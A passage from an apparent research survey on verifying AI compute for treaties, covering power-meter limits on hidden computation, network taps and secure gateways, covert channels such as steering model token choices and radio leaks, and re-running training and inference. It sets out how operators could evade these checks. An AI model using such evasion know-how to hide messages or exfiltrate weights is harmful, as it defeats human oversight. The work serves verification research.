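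Smoothing the power draw completely is harder. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) notes that storage adds to the cost of a site and wears out faster when it charges and discharges repeatedly. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) describes high-performance smoothing with large batteries as an open engineering problem. Grid engineers face the same obstacles as cheats, so these obstacles may shrink as companies build larger sites.

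The verifier can respond by putting a second meter between the batteries and the chips, or on the batteries themselves, which have to charge and discharge in time with the training. This works well if the batteries serve a whole building or a row of racks. If they are inside the racks, the verifier needs a meter in each rack, which is much less simple than measuring at the building. Extra calculations on the chips are harder to counter, because they smooth the load before it reaches any meter.

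### A limit on hidden computation

Another method uses only the total energy, not the rhythm of the power draw. Every operation consumes some energy, so the energy a site used limits how many operations it can have run. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* uses this to set an upper limit on hidden operations. It assumes that the meter is perfect and that the declared work really ran. The verifier would have to confirm the second assumption in another way, such as by re-running some of the work.

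The total energy E has three parts:

E = (r × D) + (q × H) + E₀

D is the number of declared operations and r is the energy used by each one. H is the number of hidden operations and q is the energy used by each one. E₀ is the overhead, such as idle power and cooling. The verifier knows D and the total energy E, but only has a range for r and E₀. It has to allow for the highest plausible values of both, because it can't accuse an operator whose total is no higher than honest work could have used.

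A cheat can exploit this by doing the declared work as efficiently as possible and keeping the overhead low. The energy saved is then available for hidden work:

H ≤ [ (highest r − lowest r) × D + (highest E₀ − lowest E₀) ] ÷ lowest q

Hidden work also needs time on the chip:

H ≤ time left over from declared work × top speed of hidden work

The smaller of the energy and time limits determines how much covert work is possible. More declared work loosens the energy limit, because it adds uncertainty that can hide covert work, but it also leaves less time for covert work.

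### A worked example

Measured values for one Nvidia A100 show how this works over an hour. The chip can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 1.12 × 10^18 in the hour, which we call its declared capacity. In this example, the operator declares 42% of that, or 4.7 × 10^17 operations.

Each declared operation could have used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending on the data. Multiplying the 1.09-picojoule difference by the number of operations gives about 510,000 joules. The chip's overhead is uncertain by 41.2 watts, which adds about 150,000 joules over the hour. This leaves the operator about 660,000 joules that the verifier can't account for. Hidden operations on 8-bit integers use the least energy, 0.51 picojoules each, so that is enough for 1.3 × 10^18 of them.

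At top speed, the declared work takes 42% of the hour. The chip runs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so it could perform 1.3 × 10^18 of the 8-bit operations in the remaining 58%. Both limits come to 1.16 times the number of operations the chip could perform in a full hour of declared work, so the meter can't rule out that many hidden operations.

This is the worst case. If the operator declared only 10% of capacity, the energy limit would allow hidden work of 0.47 times capacity. If it declared 90%, lack of time would reduce the limit to 0.20 times capacity. The worst case is close to normal operation, because a training run may achieve only about 40% of a chip's top speed even when it keeps the chip busy.

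The limit could overstate how much work can be hidden, because one job may not be able to combine the lowest-energy declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest-energy hidden work. In an experiment on an A100, an honest run used data that take a lot of energy to process. A dishonest run performed the same number of declared operations on data that take less energy, and used the energy saved for hidden work. It passed the verifier's test while hiding work equal to 0.41 times the chip's declared capacity. The worst case for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16 times its declared capacity.

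That demonstration counted arithmetic operations without training a model. In a separate test, useful calculations from a language model used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, about five times as much as the operations that used the least energy. The same energy savings would therefore power only about a fifth as much useful work.

### Why the energy per operation varies

An operation is a unit of arithmetic, and the energy it takes depends on how the chip carries it out. The researchers ran the same matrix multiplication in 60 ways, varying the number format, the data and where the chip stored it. The energy used per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules, a factor of about 25.

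Most of this came from the number format, which alone changed the energy by a factor of 13.5, because multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes far more circuitry than multiplying two 8-bit ones. Checking the declared format removes this uncertainty for declared work, and the worst case of 1.16 is already based on the verifier being able to do so.

The data changed the energy used by a factor of 1.88. A chip uses energy when its circuits switch between 0 and 1, so multiplying constantly changing values takes much more energy than multiplying a long series of zeros. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022) had found a similar effect, with the power of an A100 varying by up to 67% when only the values changed. According to a summary in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), the version that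 used more power completed about 4% fewer operations a second. Higher power therefore doesn't guarantee that a chip is doing more arithmetic.

Fetching data from more distant memory made only a 4% difference here, though it would matter more for a job that spends most of its time moving data. The remaining factor is voltage. Energy rises with the square of the voltage, so going from 10% below normal voltage to 10% above increases energy by a factor of about 1.5. The researchers had no permission to fix the chip's clock speed, which is linked to its voltage, so they calculated this figure from the physics of the device. An operator who controls the clock might be able to hide more than the measurements suggest.

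### What extra checks can add

The limit falls sharply if the verifier knows more about the work. Each row of the table adds one condition to those in the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Limit on hidden work, as a multiple of declared capacity |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran in the declared number format | 1.16 |
| Re-running it at a known clock speed shows how much energy it needs | 0.34 |
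| Hidden work uses as much energy per operation as the language-model calculations tested | 0.071 |
| The chip was never in its coldest idle state | 0.059 |

The second row depends on seeing the operator's clock speed, and no method for this is ready for use. Without the clock speed, re-running the work leaves the limit at about 1, which is hardly an improvement. The second row also assumes that the verifier's chips use almost the same energy as the operator's. The energy use of four A100s differed by only 2 to 3%, but if the two sides had chips from different makers, the limit might be 0.54 instead of 0.34.

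The last two rows depend on assumptions about the hidden job. An operator who found a way to do useful calculations with less energy would invalidate the third, so 0.059 is a limit on one kind of cheating and may not hold for others.

These small fractions can matter in a large cluster. A cluster of 10,000 A100s has a declared capacity of about 8 × 10^24 operations over 30 days. If the results for one chip applied to all 10,000, a fraction of 0.059 would allow about 5 × 10^23 hidden operations, or half the limit in the strictest draft agreement. The 0.41 achieved in practice would allow 3.3 × 10^24, more than three times that limit, although much of this computation might be useless for training. Both amounts are far below the limit of 10^27 in the most permissive drafts.

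The researchers do not claim that their result can be scaled up in this way. An operator with many chips can choose how to divide the declared work among them, which may create new ways to hide undeclared work. The researchers also read the energy from a counter inside the chip, whereas a meter at a building's entrance includes other consumption, which Epoch AI estimates at 1.44 watts for every watt the GPUs draw at full load. A 10% error in estimating that other consumption would equal about 14% of the GPUs' power, before counting any uncertainty about the chips themselves.

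### Why kind is easier to measure than amount

Other equipment in the building interferes much less with detecting a rhythm in the power readings than with measuring an amount of work. A steady load from pumps or lights has no cycle, so it drops out of the calculation, and the detector works even if the meter reads 10% too high. To measure an amount of work, the verifier has to subtract the overhead correctly and then convert energy into operations, using a rate that the operator can change and the meter can't measure.

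The two methods also differ in how much defeating them hinders the operator. An operator who disrupts the rhythm of a training run has to waste time or train less efficiently, unless there is smoothing equipment in front of the meter. Using less energy on declared work, which defeats the other method, does not slow the hidden work.

A faint rhythm in the power draw that appears in slightly more windows than expected becomes convincing evidence if the recording is long enough. A longer recording doesn't help limit hidden work, because the limit is a fraction of capacity. The total amount of work that could be hidden therefore grows in proportion to the length of the recording, and is 30 times as large over a month as over a day.

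The meter is therefore most useful at a site where no training is allowed. Many proposed agreements instead permit training below a certain number of operations. A site that keeps to the limit could then show the same rhythm in its power draw as one that exceeds it, so the verifier would need to know the size of the run, which a power meter measures poorly.

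## Recording the traffic in and out of a cluster

Network traffic can provide a record of which jobs ran, which a power meter cannot. A job needs instructions and data to start, and its results are of little use to the operator until they leave the cluster. A verifier can put network taps on the cables that carry this data and later compare the recordings with what the operator declared. Operators will not want to show a rival their models or their customers' messages, so much of the research on taps is about making a record that the verifier can trust without being able to read it.

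### Where to put the taps

A tap close to the chips can capture more of their work, but it is harder to install. The links between chips in a server carry terabytes a second, and Baker and colleagues conclude that tapping them would mean modifying some of the most advanced and proprietary hardware in the cluster. Links between servers carry about 100 gigabytes a second and use more standard parts. But a tap on these links that stored everything would still fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so the verifier would have to keep random samples.

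Between racks, data usually travels as light through glass fibre, and a simple splitter can divert 5 or 10% of the light to a tap. Inside a rack, data often travels through copper, where a tap needs electronics to receive the signal and resend it. In the research note *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya expects copper taps to need the cooperation of chip or switch makers and at least a year of preparation before manufacturing. The table shows Cankaya's estimates of material costs alongside the secrets at stake in each place.

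| Position of the tap | What passes through it | What a leak could expose | What it can miss | Share of data-centre cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between chips in a server or rack | Intermediate results of jobs that use several chips | Details of the model and the data it is processing | Work that fits on one chip | No estimate |
| Back-end links between racks or larger groups | Gradients and other intermediate results | Details of the model and its training | Work that stays within one rack or group | 0.2–1.5% |
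| Back-end links to storage | Training data, models and saved snapshots | Complete models and datasets | Undeclared use of a model that is already loaded | 0.3–0.5% |
| Front-end links | Prompts, answers, commands and file transfers | Customers' messages and any files sent | Anything that stays inside the cluster | Under 0.01% |

Back-end taps may become less useful as manufacturers connect more chips into a single group. Google's groups can exceed 9,000 accelerators, and Cankaya warns that a frontier training run could finish inside one group without sending any traffic over the links between groups.

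Front-end traffic has to pass through the few cables that leave the building, and there is much less of it. Cankaya calculates that 256 Nvidia GPUs of the H100's generation can generate 385,000 tokens a second. If a service sends each token to the user separately, with about 250 bytes of formatting, the group sends 96 megabytes, or 0.77 gigabits (Gbit), a second. A site with 200,000 GPUs would send about 600 Gbit/s. Even if the true figure were 100 times higher, the taps would cost about $885,000, at a site worth $9.3 billion. The estimate allows this wide margin because Cankaya had no data on what else crosses a real data centre's front-end links.

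Encrypted recordings are useful only if somebody can supply the keys. Operators usually hold the keys and could give them to a secure facility after a session ends. Some newer chips hide the keys even from the machine's owner, which protects customers from a dishonest host but would also make the recordings unreadable. An agreement might have to forbid this feature on tapped links.

### Capping the bandwidth

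Scher and Thiergart propose capping a group's external links at a speed that is enough for text. This avoids most of these problems because nobody has to read the traffic. Cankaya's group of 256 GPUs needs less than 1 Gbit/s to serve users, while its links to other groups can carry 204,800 Gbit/s during training. A full set of gradients for a model the size of Llama 3 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, at two bytes per weight. Sending it would take about 0.03 seconds over the uncapped links and 1.8 hours at 1 Gbit/s.

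A delay of 1.8 hours is prohibitive if the groups exchange gradients every few seconds, but not if they exchange updates once a day. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, warns that training can adapt to far lower bandwidth with a moderate loss of efficiency. A bandwidth cap might therefore make a large covert run less efficient without preventing it.

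A group can also be large enough to train a model on its own. At 40% of their peak speed, 256 H100s would need about four months to reach 10^24 operations, the limit in the strictest draft agreement, and 9,000 would need about three days. The cap would not slow either group, so it has to be combined with a limit on group size.

Very small groups would make inference less efficient. Operators often use some machines to process prompts and others to generate answers. Because large amounts of data pass between the two sets, both would have to fit inside the same group. Even where a cap works, the verifier doesn't know what the group is computing.

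### Cleaning, re-timing and hashing

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes passing all front-end traffic through a "Secure Gateway Device". The device would sit just inside the point where the operator removes the encryption used on the internet. It would let the verifier check the traffic later, and would remove most of the places where the operator could hide a message in it.

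The gateway first cleans the traffic. Data travels in packets, each with a payload (the content) and a header (the delivery details). The sender can choose some header values freely and use them to carry a hidden message. Choosing between two port numbers, for example, conveys one bit, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections a second. The gateway replaces these values with random ones and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right connection. Fixed values would also remove the hidden message, but outsiders could predict them and hijack connections.

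The gateway then re-times the packets, because the gaps between them can also carry a message. It holds them briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule. A 100 Gbit/s link can carry up to 625,000 small packets in a 10-millisecond window, so an operator who varied the number sent could still convey 19 bits per window, or 1,900 bits a second. The order in which packets from different connections leave could convey far more. Cankaya and colleagues would therefore fix both the order and the number of packets from each connection. The operator could then signal mainly by opening and closing connections, which happens much less often.

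The gateway also computes a hash of the payloads, which is a short string of fixed length derived from the data. The same data always gives the same hash, but it is practically impossible to reconstruct the data from the hash or to find different data with the same hash. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. Once the verifier has a hash, the operator can't pass off a more innocent version of the data as the original.

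The verifier might still guess short messages. If a hash covered a single token and nothing unpredictable, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens a model can produce and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues recommend sending at least ten tokens together, or computing one hash over many packets, so that there are too many possibilities to search.

Storing the recorded traffic is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the operator of a 100,000-GPU cluster would have to keep at most 1,260 petabytes a year. The disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. Most of the data is formatting around each token, which the operator could compress or reconstruct.

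### Trust without a shared processor

The operator may suspect that a hashing processor built by the verifier sends out secrets, while the verifier may suspect that one built by the operator falsifies hashes. It is hard to build a processor that both sides trust, because a manufacturer can hide a malicious change in a chip so well that even an electron microscope may not reveal it. Cankaya notes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

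The gateway avoids the problem by using optical splitters to let each side check the other's processors. A splitter can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together so that light entering one leaves through both. It has no electronics to tamper with, and inspectors from either side can examine it under a microscope.

The verifier's processor sends its hashes along a fibre with a splitter, which gives the operator an identical copy. The operator has the original data, so it can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else went out. The verifier's processor could still hide a message in the timing of the hashes, so they pass through an operator-controlled device that forwards them at its own pace. Another splitter then returns a copy to the verifier's processor, which checks that the device did not change the hashes.

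The random values for the packet headers raise a similar problem, because whoever chose them could use them to send messages. The two sides therefore generate them jointly, in a procedure equivalent to flipping a coin:

1. Each side secretly picks a 0 or a 1 and sends the other a commitment, a coded form that hides the choice but prevents any later change.
2. Both sides reveal their choices and check them against the commitments.
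3. If the choices match, the result is 0. If they differ, it is 1.

The result is random as long as at least one side chose at random. The two sides can produce these values in bulk beforehand, so the procedure doesn't delay traffic. The gateway has to use the values in order, and both sides can use splitters to check that it does.

Each side still needs processors it trusts, and inspectors have to confirm that the cables run where they should. The two sides also need a rule for disagreements. A malicious device can leak one bit each time it deliberately causes a fault, so Cankaya suggests starting an investigation when faults exceed a set limit.

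### Demanding the data behind a hash

The verifier can later pick hashes at random and challenge the operator to produce the data they were computed from. The operator enters the data into an isolated facility, which recomputes the hashes and repeats the declared computation. The facility reports only what the two sides have agreed to disclose, such as whether the records passed. An operator who cannot supply matching data fails the challenge.

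The operator needs careful records to reproduce a hash. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each carrying one token, and the model gives two answers, of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second, so the operator has to supply both prompts to reproduce it.

The verifier needs to challenge only a small sample. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the probability of finding at least one false record is

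P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If 0.1% of records are false and the verifier checks 3,200, the probability of finding no false records is 0.999^3,200, or about 4%, so the verifier has a 96% chance of catching the operator. The total number of records hardly affects this, so a large cluster needs about as many checks as a small one. But if the operator falsifies only 0.01% of records, 3,200 checks have a 27% chance of including a false one, and the verifier needs 32,000 checks to get back to 96%.

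The formula also assumes that the facility recognises every false record and never rejects an honest one. If 0.1% of records are false, a sample of 3,200 contains about three false records. But if the facility wrongly rejected one honest record in 1,000, an honest operator would also have about three records rejected, and the verifier could not tell an honest operator from a dishonest one. The sample's usefulness therefore depends on how accurately the facility can repeat the computation.

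### Messages hidden in a model's answers

The gateway cleans headers but does not change the payload, and a model's answers have plenty of room for hidden messages. A language model usually chooses each token at random from several plausible ones. A dishonest operator could steer these choices to encode a message for an accomplice posing as a customer.

Repeating the computation with the same random numbers exposes most of this steering. It can't expose all of it, because honest runs also differ slightly through rounding errors, and the verifier has to tolerate those differences. Rinberg and colleagues tested such a check on an open model and found that less than 0.5% of the theoretical capacity of 17 bits per token could get through. Cankaya and colleagues round the result to 0.1 bit per token. For a cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each generate 2,000 tokens a second, the leak would be

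200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second (40 Mbit/s)

One terabyte is 8 × 10^12 bits, so someone could copy a model of that size out of the cluster in 200,000 seconds, or 2.3 days. Without the check, they could do it in about 20 minutes.

This is the worst case, with every GPU generating answers at full speed and the operator steering all of them. Accomplices would also have to collect the answers, and if they received 1% of the output, leaking the same model would take 230 days. Cankaya and colleagues still expect this leak to be orders of magnitude larger than all the others that remain. Faked hardware failures, for instance, could convey only about 1,000 bits a day if the operator kept to the normal failure rate.

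The leak would shrink towards zero if operators could make their computations exactly repeatable, because the verifier would have no differences to tolerate. Cankaya and colleagues cite software from the Chinese company DeepSeek that does this in a working model, supposedly with little loss of speed. They also suggest having the gateway add just enough noise to the model's token probabilities to mask rounding differences, though the cluster and the gateway would have to communicate for every token.

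### Covert work behind the gateway

The gateway limits what an operator can export but does not itself stop the chips from doing covert work. Instructions can enter easily, because users may write whatever they like in a prompt and Cankaya and colleagues place no limit on hidden messages in incoming traffic. A covert training run could continue for months and save its model on disks inside the building. The gateway would have nothing to record until the operator tried to send out the model or its answers. An operator who intended to abandon the agreement could wait, expel the inspectors and then use the model.

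The hashes can still provide evidence that no covert work took place if the challenged records account for nearly all of the cluster's chip-hours. This is harder at a site that serves users, because chips sit idle when demand falls at night.

Other measures could cover those idle hours. Back-end taps could sample the gradients that a large training run must exchange. A memory test like the one by Monfared and colleagues would also erase a covert model if the test filled the machines completely with random data. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their disks. The test would have to be repeated often, and the operator would lose computing time during each one.

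None of these measures applies to an undeclared site. The forum post *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* calls this problem very important but leaves it out of scope.

### Sealing the building

The gateway is also useless if data can leave the building by another route. MIRI's review examines whether inspectors could block leaks through radio waves, power lines, sound and heat. It proposes tolerating leaks of a few thousand bits a second, which would make the defences much cheaper than a perfect seal. At 5,000 bits a second, sending out a model with 70 billion weights stored at one byte each would take more than three years.

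Sending text out of a cluster takes much less capacity than sending out a model. At 16 bits per token, 5,000 bits a second is about 27 million tokens a day. That is a negligible share of a large cluster's output, but it could easily contain the findings of a covert research project. The proposed limit would therefore protect against the theft of models and large covert services, but not against every valuable covert use of the chips.

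The review's main tool is the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the highest rate at which a channel can carry information:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the rate in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band, and S/N is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. A verifier can lower the rate by weakening the signal or adding noise. For example, a radio band one gigahertz wide stays below 1,000 bits per second only if the signal is about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise.

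Heat changes too slowly to carry much information, so MIRI doesn't propose a defence against it. Radio, sound and power lines each need several defences, such as metal enclosures, filters, artificial noise and sensors that detect forbidden signals. With commercial power filters alone, a group of racks could still send 0.6 to 4.3 Mbit/s across its 64 power cables. MIRI expects added noise to reduce this to tens of bits a second per cable. Inspectors would make unannounced visits to look for hidden transmitters, and would take some machines apart. Like Shavit's scheme, these measures rely on the operator fearing getting caught.

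MIRI estimates that materials would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for eight racks worth $32 million, or about 0.1 to 0.5% of the racks' value. Guards and inspections would cost more. Dismantling ten racks to search for hidden parts could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware each time.

MIRI's review is based on three weeks of reading, and it recommends building a prototype and having experts attack it before anyone relies on the design. Published estimates of how fast data could leak also vary widely. In a note last updated in April 2026, Cankaya gives about 1,000 bits a second at three metres as one of the fastest leaks demonstrated from an isolated computer. A month later, MIRI's review cited an experiment in which radio emissions from ordinary computer parts carried 100,000 bits a second through a concrete wall. At that rate, leaking a model with 70 billion weights would take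 about two months.

### Tests on real hardware

Cankaya and colleagues have published a design and a software simulation of the gateway. The simulation processed about 39 Mbit/s, a twentieth of what 256 GPUs would send. They expect a small demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months.

Engineers have built some of the parts for other purposes. Germany's stock exchange uses 60 specialised network devices to copy and timestamp its traffic, and researchers have cleaned packet headers at 100 Gbit/s on a programmable network switch. For a treaty, Cankaya would prefer a header cleaner built directly into reconfigurable circuits, which would be harder to attack through software. Cankaya writes that nobody has made one yet.

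Amodo Design, an engineering company, tested the hashing step on real equipment in *Network Traffic Hashing* (2026). A server with a 32-core processor hashed traffic as it arrived from another machine over a 400 Gbit/s link. The server kept up when packets were 1,500 bytes or longer, but not when they were 512 bytes or shorter. A packet carrying a single token and its formatting falls into the shorter range, which is another reason to send several tokens together. Speed would matter less on the front-end links of a small group, which carry under 1 Gbit/s.

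The choice of hash is a more serious difficulty. The algorithms that kept up with 1,500-byte packets use a secret key. The operator in the gateway design would need that key because it has to recompute the hashes, but these algorithms are not designed to stop someone who has the key from finding different data with the same hash. BLAKE3, which needs no key, kept up only with 9,000-byte packets.

Amodo Design also tried a specialised network processor, which would take up less space than a server, but it reached only about 162 Gbit/s. The company doubts that putting a server on every link would be acceptable where a verifier must monitor more than 10,000 links, and it plans to test reconfigurable circuits next.

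## Re-running and proving declared work

The hashes from a network tap stop an operator from changing its records later, but they don't show whether the declared computation produced the recorded results. A verifier can check this by repeating some of the work on trusted hardware, or the operator can supply a cryptographic proof. Both methods are easiest for inference, where each request is a small job. A training run may occupy thousands of chips for months, so a verifier can usually repeat only short stretches of it.

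### Checking a record of training

Under the scheme in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an accelerator's firmware (its built-in control software) interrupts the chip at random moments and copies the model weights in its memory. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in innocent weights beforehand. The firmware computes a hash of the copy and stores the hash for inspectors, while the operator keeps the weights.

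The operator also keeps a record of each training run: the settings, the training data in order, and full copies of the weights at regular intervals, known as checkpoints. The check then has four steps:

1. An inspector reads a hash from a randomly chosen chip.
2. The operator hands over hashes of the training record that supposedly produced those weights.
3. The operator loads the real record into a small, isolated cluster that both sides trust, and the cluster checks it against the hashes.
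4. The cluster picks several pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. It starts from the earlier one, repeats the training steps in between, and compares the result with the later one.

The cluster accepts a stretch of training if

‖W′ − W‖ < ε

W is the later checkpoint in the record and W′ is the result of the re-run. The bars stand for the distance between the two sets of weights, and ε is a small tolerance for differences between honest runs. Once the verifier trusts the record, it can work out how much computation the run used and test the finished model.

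The number of chips to inspect depends on how many took part in the run and how often they save snapshots:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q × (1 − e^(−fM)))] × (M ÷ T)

Here s is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period of M days, and p is the desired probability of catching the run. The run lasts T days and uses a share q of the owner's chips, each of which saves an average of f snapshots a day. The term 1 − e^(−fM) is the chance that a chip saves at least one snapshot during the period. With an average of one snapshot every ten days and a 30-day period, that chance is 95%.

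Suppose a run of 9.9 × 10^24 operations lasts a year. It would need 314 H100s running at full speed, or 0.314% of the chips of an owner with 100,000. The formula gives about 63 inspections a month, or 771 over the year, for a 90% chance of finding an incriminating snapshot.

| Size of run to detect (FLOP) | Inspections a year, owner has 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, owner has 10 million chips |
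|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

Real runs don't use chips at full speed. At 40% of peak, a run would occupy two and a half times as many chips, so inspectors would need correspondingly fewer visits. But a snapshot from the permitted part of a run can't prove a violation, so the formula only covers runs that reach twice the size in the table. A verifier who wants to catch a run as it crosses the limit has to use half the limit in the calculation.

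Shavit also estimated how many inspectors a worldwide system would need. Detecting runs of about 10^25 operations among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take around 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the system would need 232 inspectors, fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Using Koopmanschap and Barten's count of 20.2 million chips would roughly double the number of inspectors. The larger obstacle is that many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. The firmware also cannot easily distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so Shavit expects that some chips would have to be exempt.

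### Forged training records

A dishonest operator could write a false record that leads to the right weights. Researchers first developed segment re-running, which they called "proof of learning", so that developers could prove they had trained a model. Others later produced forgeries that passed the test. A treaty verifier faces a harder problem, because the operator has the true record to work from and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the original run. Shavit left a provably secure method as an open problem.

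Two rules would make forgery harder. The first would require every run to start from weights generated by a short random seed, so that an operator can't present one long run as several short ones that each begin where the last stopped. The second would require the operator to commit to the settings and the order of the data before training begins, before it knows which weights the snapshots will capture. The second rule is difficult to apply to reinforcement learning, because the model learns from its own attempts and so the data don't exist in advance.

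An auditor with enough computing power could instead repeat the whole run. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, the auditor and the developer both save hashes of the weights as they train. If the final weights differ, they compare the hashes from the midpoint of the run, then from the midpoint of the half that contains the first difference, and so on. About 20 comparisons would find the first disputed step among a million. The method needs a second full training run and close control of rounding differences, so it suits serious disputes better than routine inspections.

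### Why honest runs give different answers

To re-run inference, the verifier feeds in the prompt and the operator's answer together and calculates what the model would have predicted at each position. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that processing the whole text at once is often three to five times faster than generating it token by token.

The verifier's results usually differ slightly from the operator's, even if both are honest. Chips round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00 after rounding, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01.

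The order depends on the chip, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip processes together. A tiny difference can change which token the model picks, which then changes the rest of the answer. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, a model given the same prompt 1,000 times produced 80 different answers, even though the software always chose the most likely token.

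### Setting a tolerance

DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", measures how far each token in the operator's answer is from the one the verifier would have chosen. Most serving software adds a random number to each candidate token's score and picks the highest total. If the operator discloses the seed behind the random numbers, the verifier can reproduce them. The divergence for one token is then

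d = max(ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ) − (ℓₜ + T × gₜ)

The first term is the highest total in the verifier's calculation, and the second is the total for t, the token the operator reported. ℓ is the model's score for a token, g is its random number, and T is the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice. If the verifier and the operator choose the same token, d is zero. This happened for more than 98% of tokens in honest runs. Rounding differences mostly change the choice when totals are nearly equal, which gives small values of d, while a different model produces larger values more often. The verifier limits the effect of extreme values, averages d over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold.

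To set the threshold, Karvonen and colleagues ran three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters honestly on different chips and software. Then they made one deliberate change at a time, collecting about a million tokens for each setup. The table shows how many tokens the detector needed to separate honest and altered runs almost perfectly at false-alarm rates of up to 1%.

| Change to the declared work | 8-billion-parameter models | 30-billion-parameter model, mixed chips |
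|---|---|---|
| Model weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16 | 100–500 tokens | A few thousand |
| Wrong random seed | 100–500 tokens | A few thousand |
| Stored context compressed to 8 bits | 1,000–5,000 tokens | Detected |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | Up to a few thousand tokens | Not reliably detected |

Of these changes, compressing the weights matters most for covert work, because an operator who declares 16-bit weights but uses 4-bit ones may finish the declared work sooner and have chip time left over. Simpler tests that only measure how likely the answer was are easy to evade, because the operator can adjust the temperature until the average likelihood matches the declared model's. DiFR still detected compressed models after this adjustment.

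The last row shows how a generous tolerance weakens detection. When the verifier used the same chips and software as the operator, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the change in temperature. One honest software package differed from the others about as much as the compressed context did, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their honest reference. A verifier would also have to decide whether to allow such software, and every extra variation that an agreement permits makes cheating harder to detect.

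The operator can also save compressed fingerprints of the model's internal values while it generates an answer. With these, Karvonen and colleagues detected 4-bit weights from only two tokens. An earlier method, *TOPLOC*, stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens and made no errors in its own tests, but Karvonen and colleagues found that its single threshold missed subtle changes such as lower-precision weights. Fingerprints show only that the model processed the text, not that it wrote it, because an operator could write any text, run the declared model over it and submit genuine fingerprints.

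### Exact repetition

A tolerance may be unnecessary if the operator records the right details. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports bit-for-bit identical results when the chip model, software, number format, division of work between chips and batch size all stayed the same. Results also matched across different cards of the same chip model. The only true randomness came from certain programs for compressed AI models, in which parallel parts of the chip add their results in whatever order they finish.

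Most of these details rarely change while a model is in service, so the operator mainly has to log the batch size, which adds one number for each pass through the model. The verifier doesn't need the same chips as the operator. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that predicts the exact results of four types of Nvidia chip, and tested it on a full pass through a model with 4 billion parameters.

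Exact results can also expose some hidden work. If an operator adds an undeclared request to a batch, the batch size changes, which usually alters the rounding errors in the declared answers. But a hidden request could go unnoticed, because some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, and batch size made no difference when the chip was processing prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens. Software that gives the same result regardless of batch size would help stop operators from hiding messages in answers, but it would also remove this clue.

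### Accounting for everything else

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, an essay by Amodo, the engineering company that tested traffic hashing, lists claims that governments might want to prove, including that certain computing power is used only for inference, not training. Re-running can confirm that the declared inference took place, but an operator could pass every check and still train a model in the remaining time.

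Baker and colleagues would therefore compare the declared work with an estimate of everything the chips did. The verifier adds up the chip time each declared job should have taken and compares the total with readings from power meters or other sensors. Any unexplained gap could include covert work. Energy readings set only a loose limit on how much work the chips could have done, so the comparison depends heavily on knowing how efficiently the declared jobs could have run. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved research problem.

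Small errors in that estimate matter. Suppose an operator claims that its software reaches 35% of the chips' peak speed when it actually reaches 40%. The declared work then takes seven-eighths of the time claimed. On 10,000 H100s, the remaining eighth of the time would allow about 1.3 × 10^24 hidden operations in 30 days, which is more than the strictest draft agreement permits for a whole training run. Measurements on a small trusted cluster may not show the true speed, because a small cluster lacks the communication delays of a large one.

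Filling the spare memory with random data would leave no room for a covert model, whatever the timing figures show. The research note *Notes on software based compute usage verification* credits this "memory exhaustion" idea to Luke Marks and Daniel Reuter, but warns that the note probably contains major errors.

Shavit adds that several owners could each contribute a few chips to a shared run, so that no owner's share looks large. An international verifier would have to sample all the owners' chips as if they belonged to one owner.

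### Cryptographic proofs

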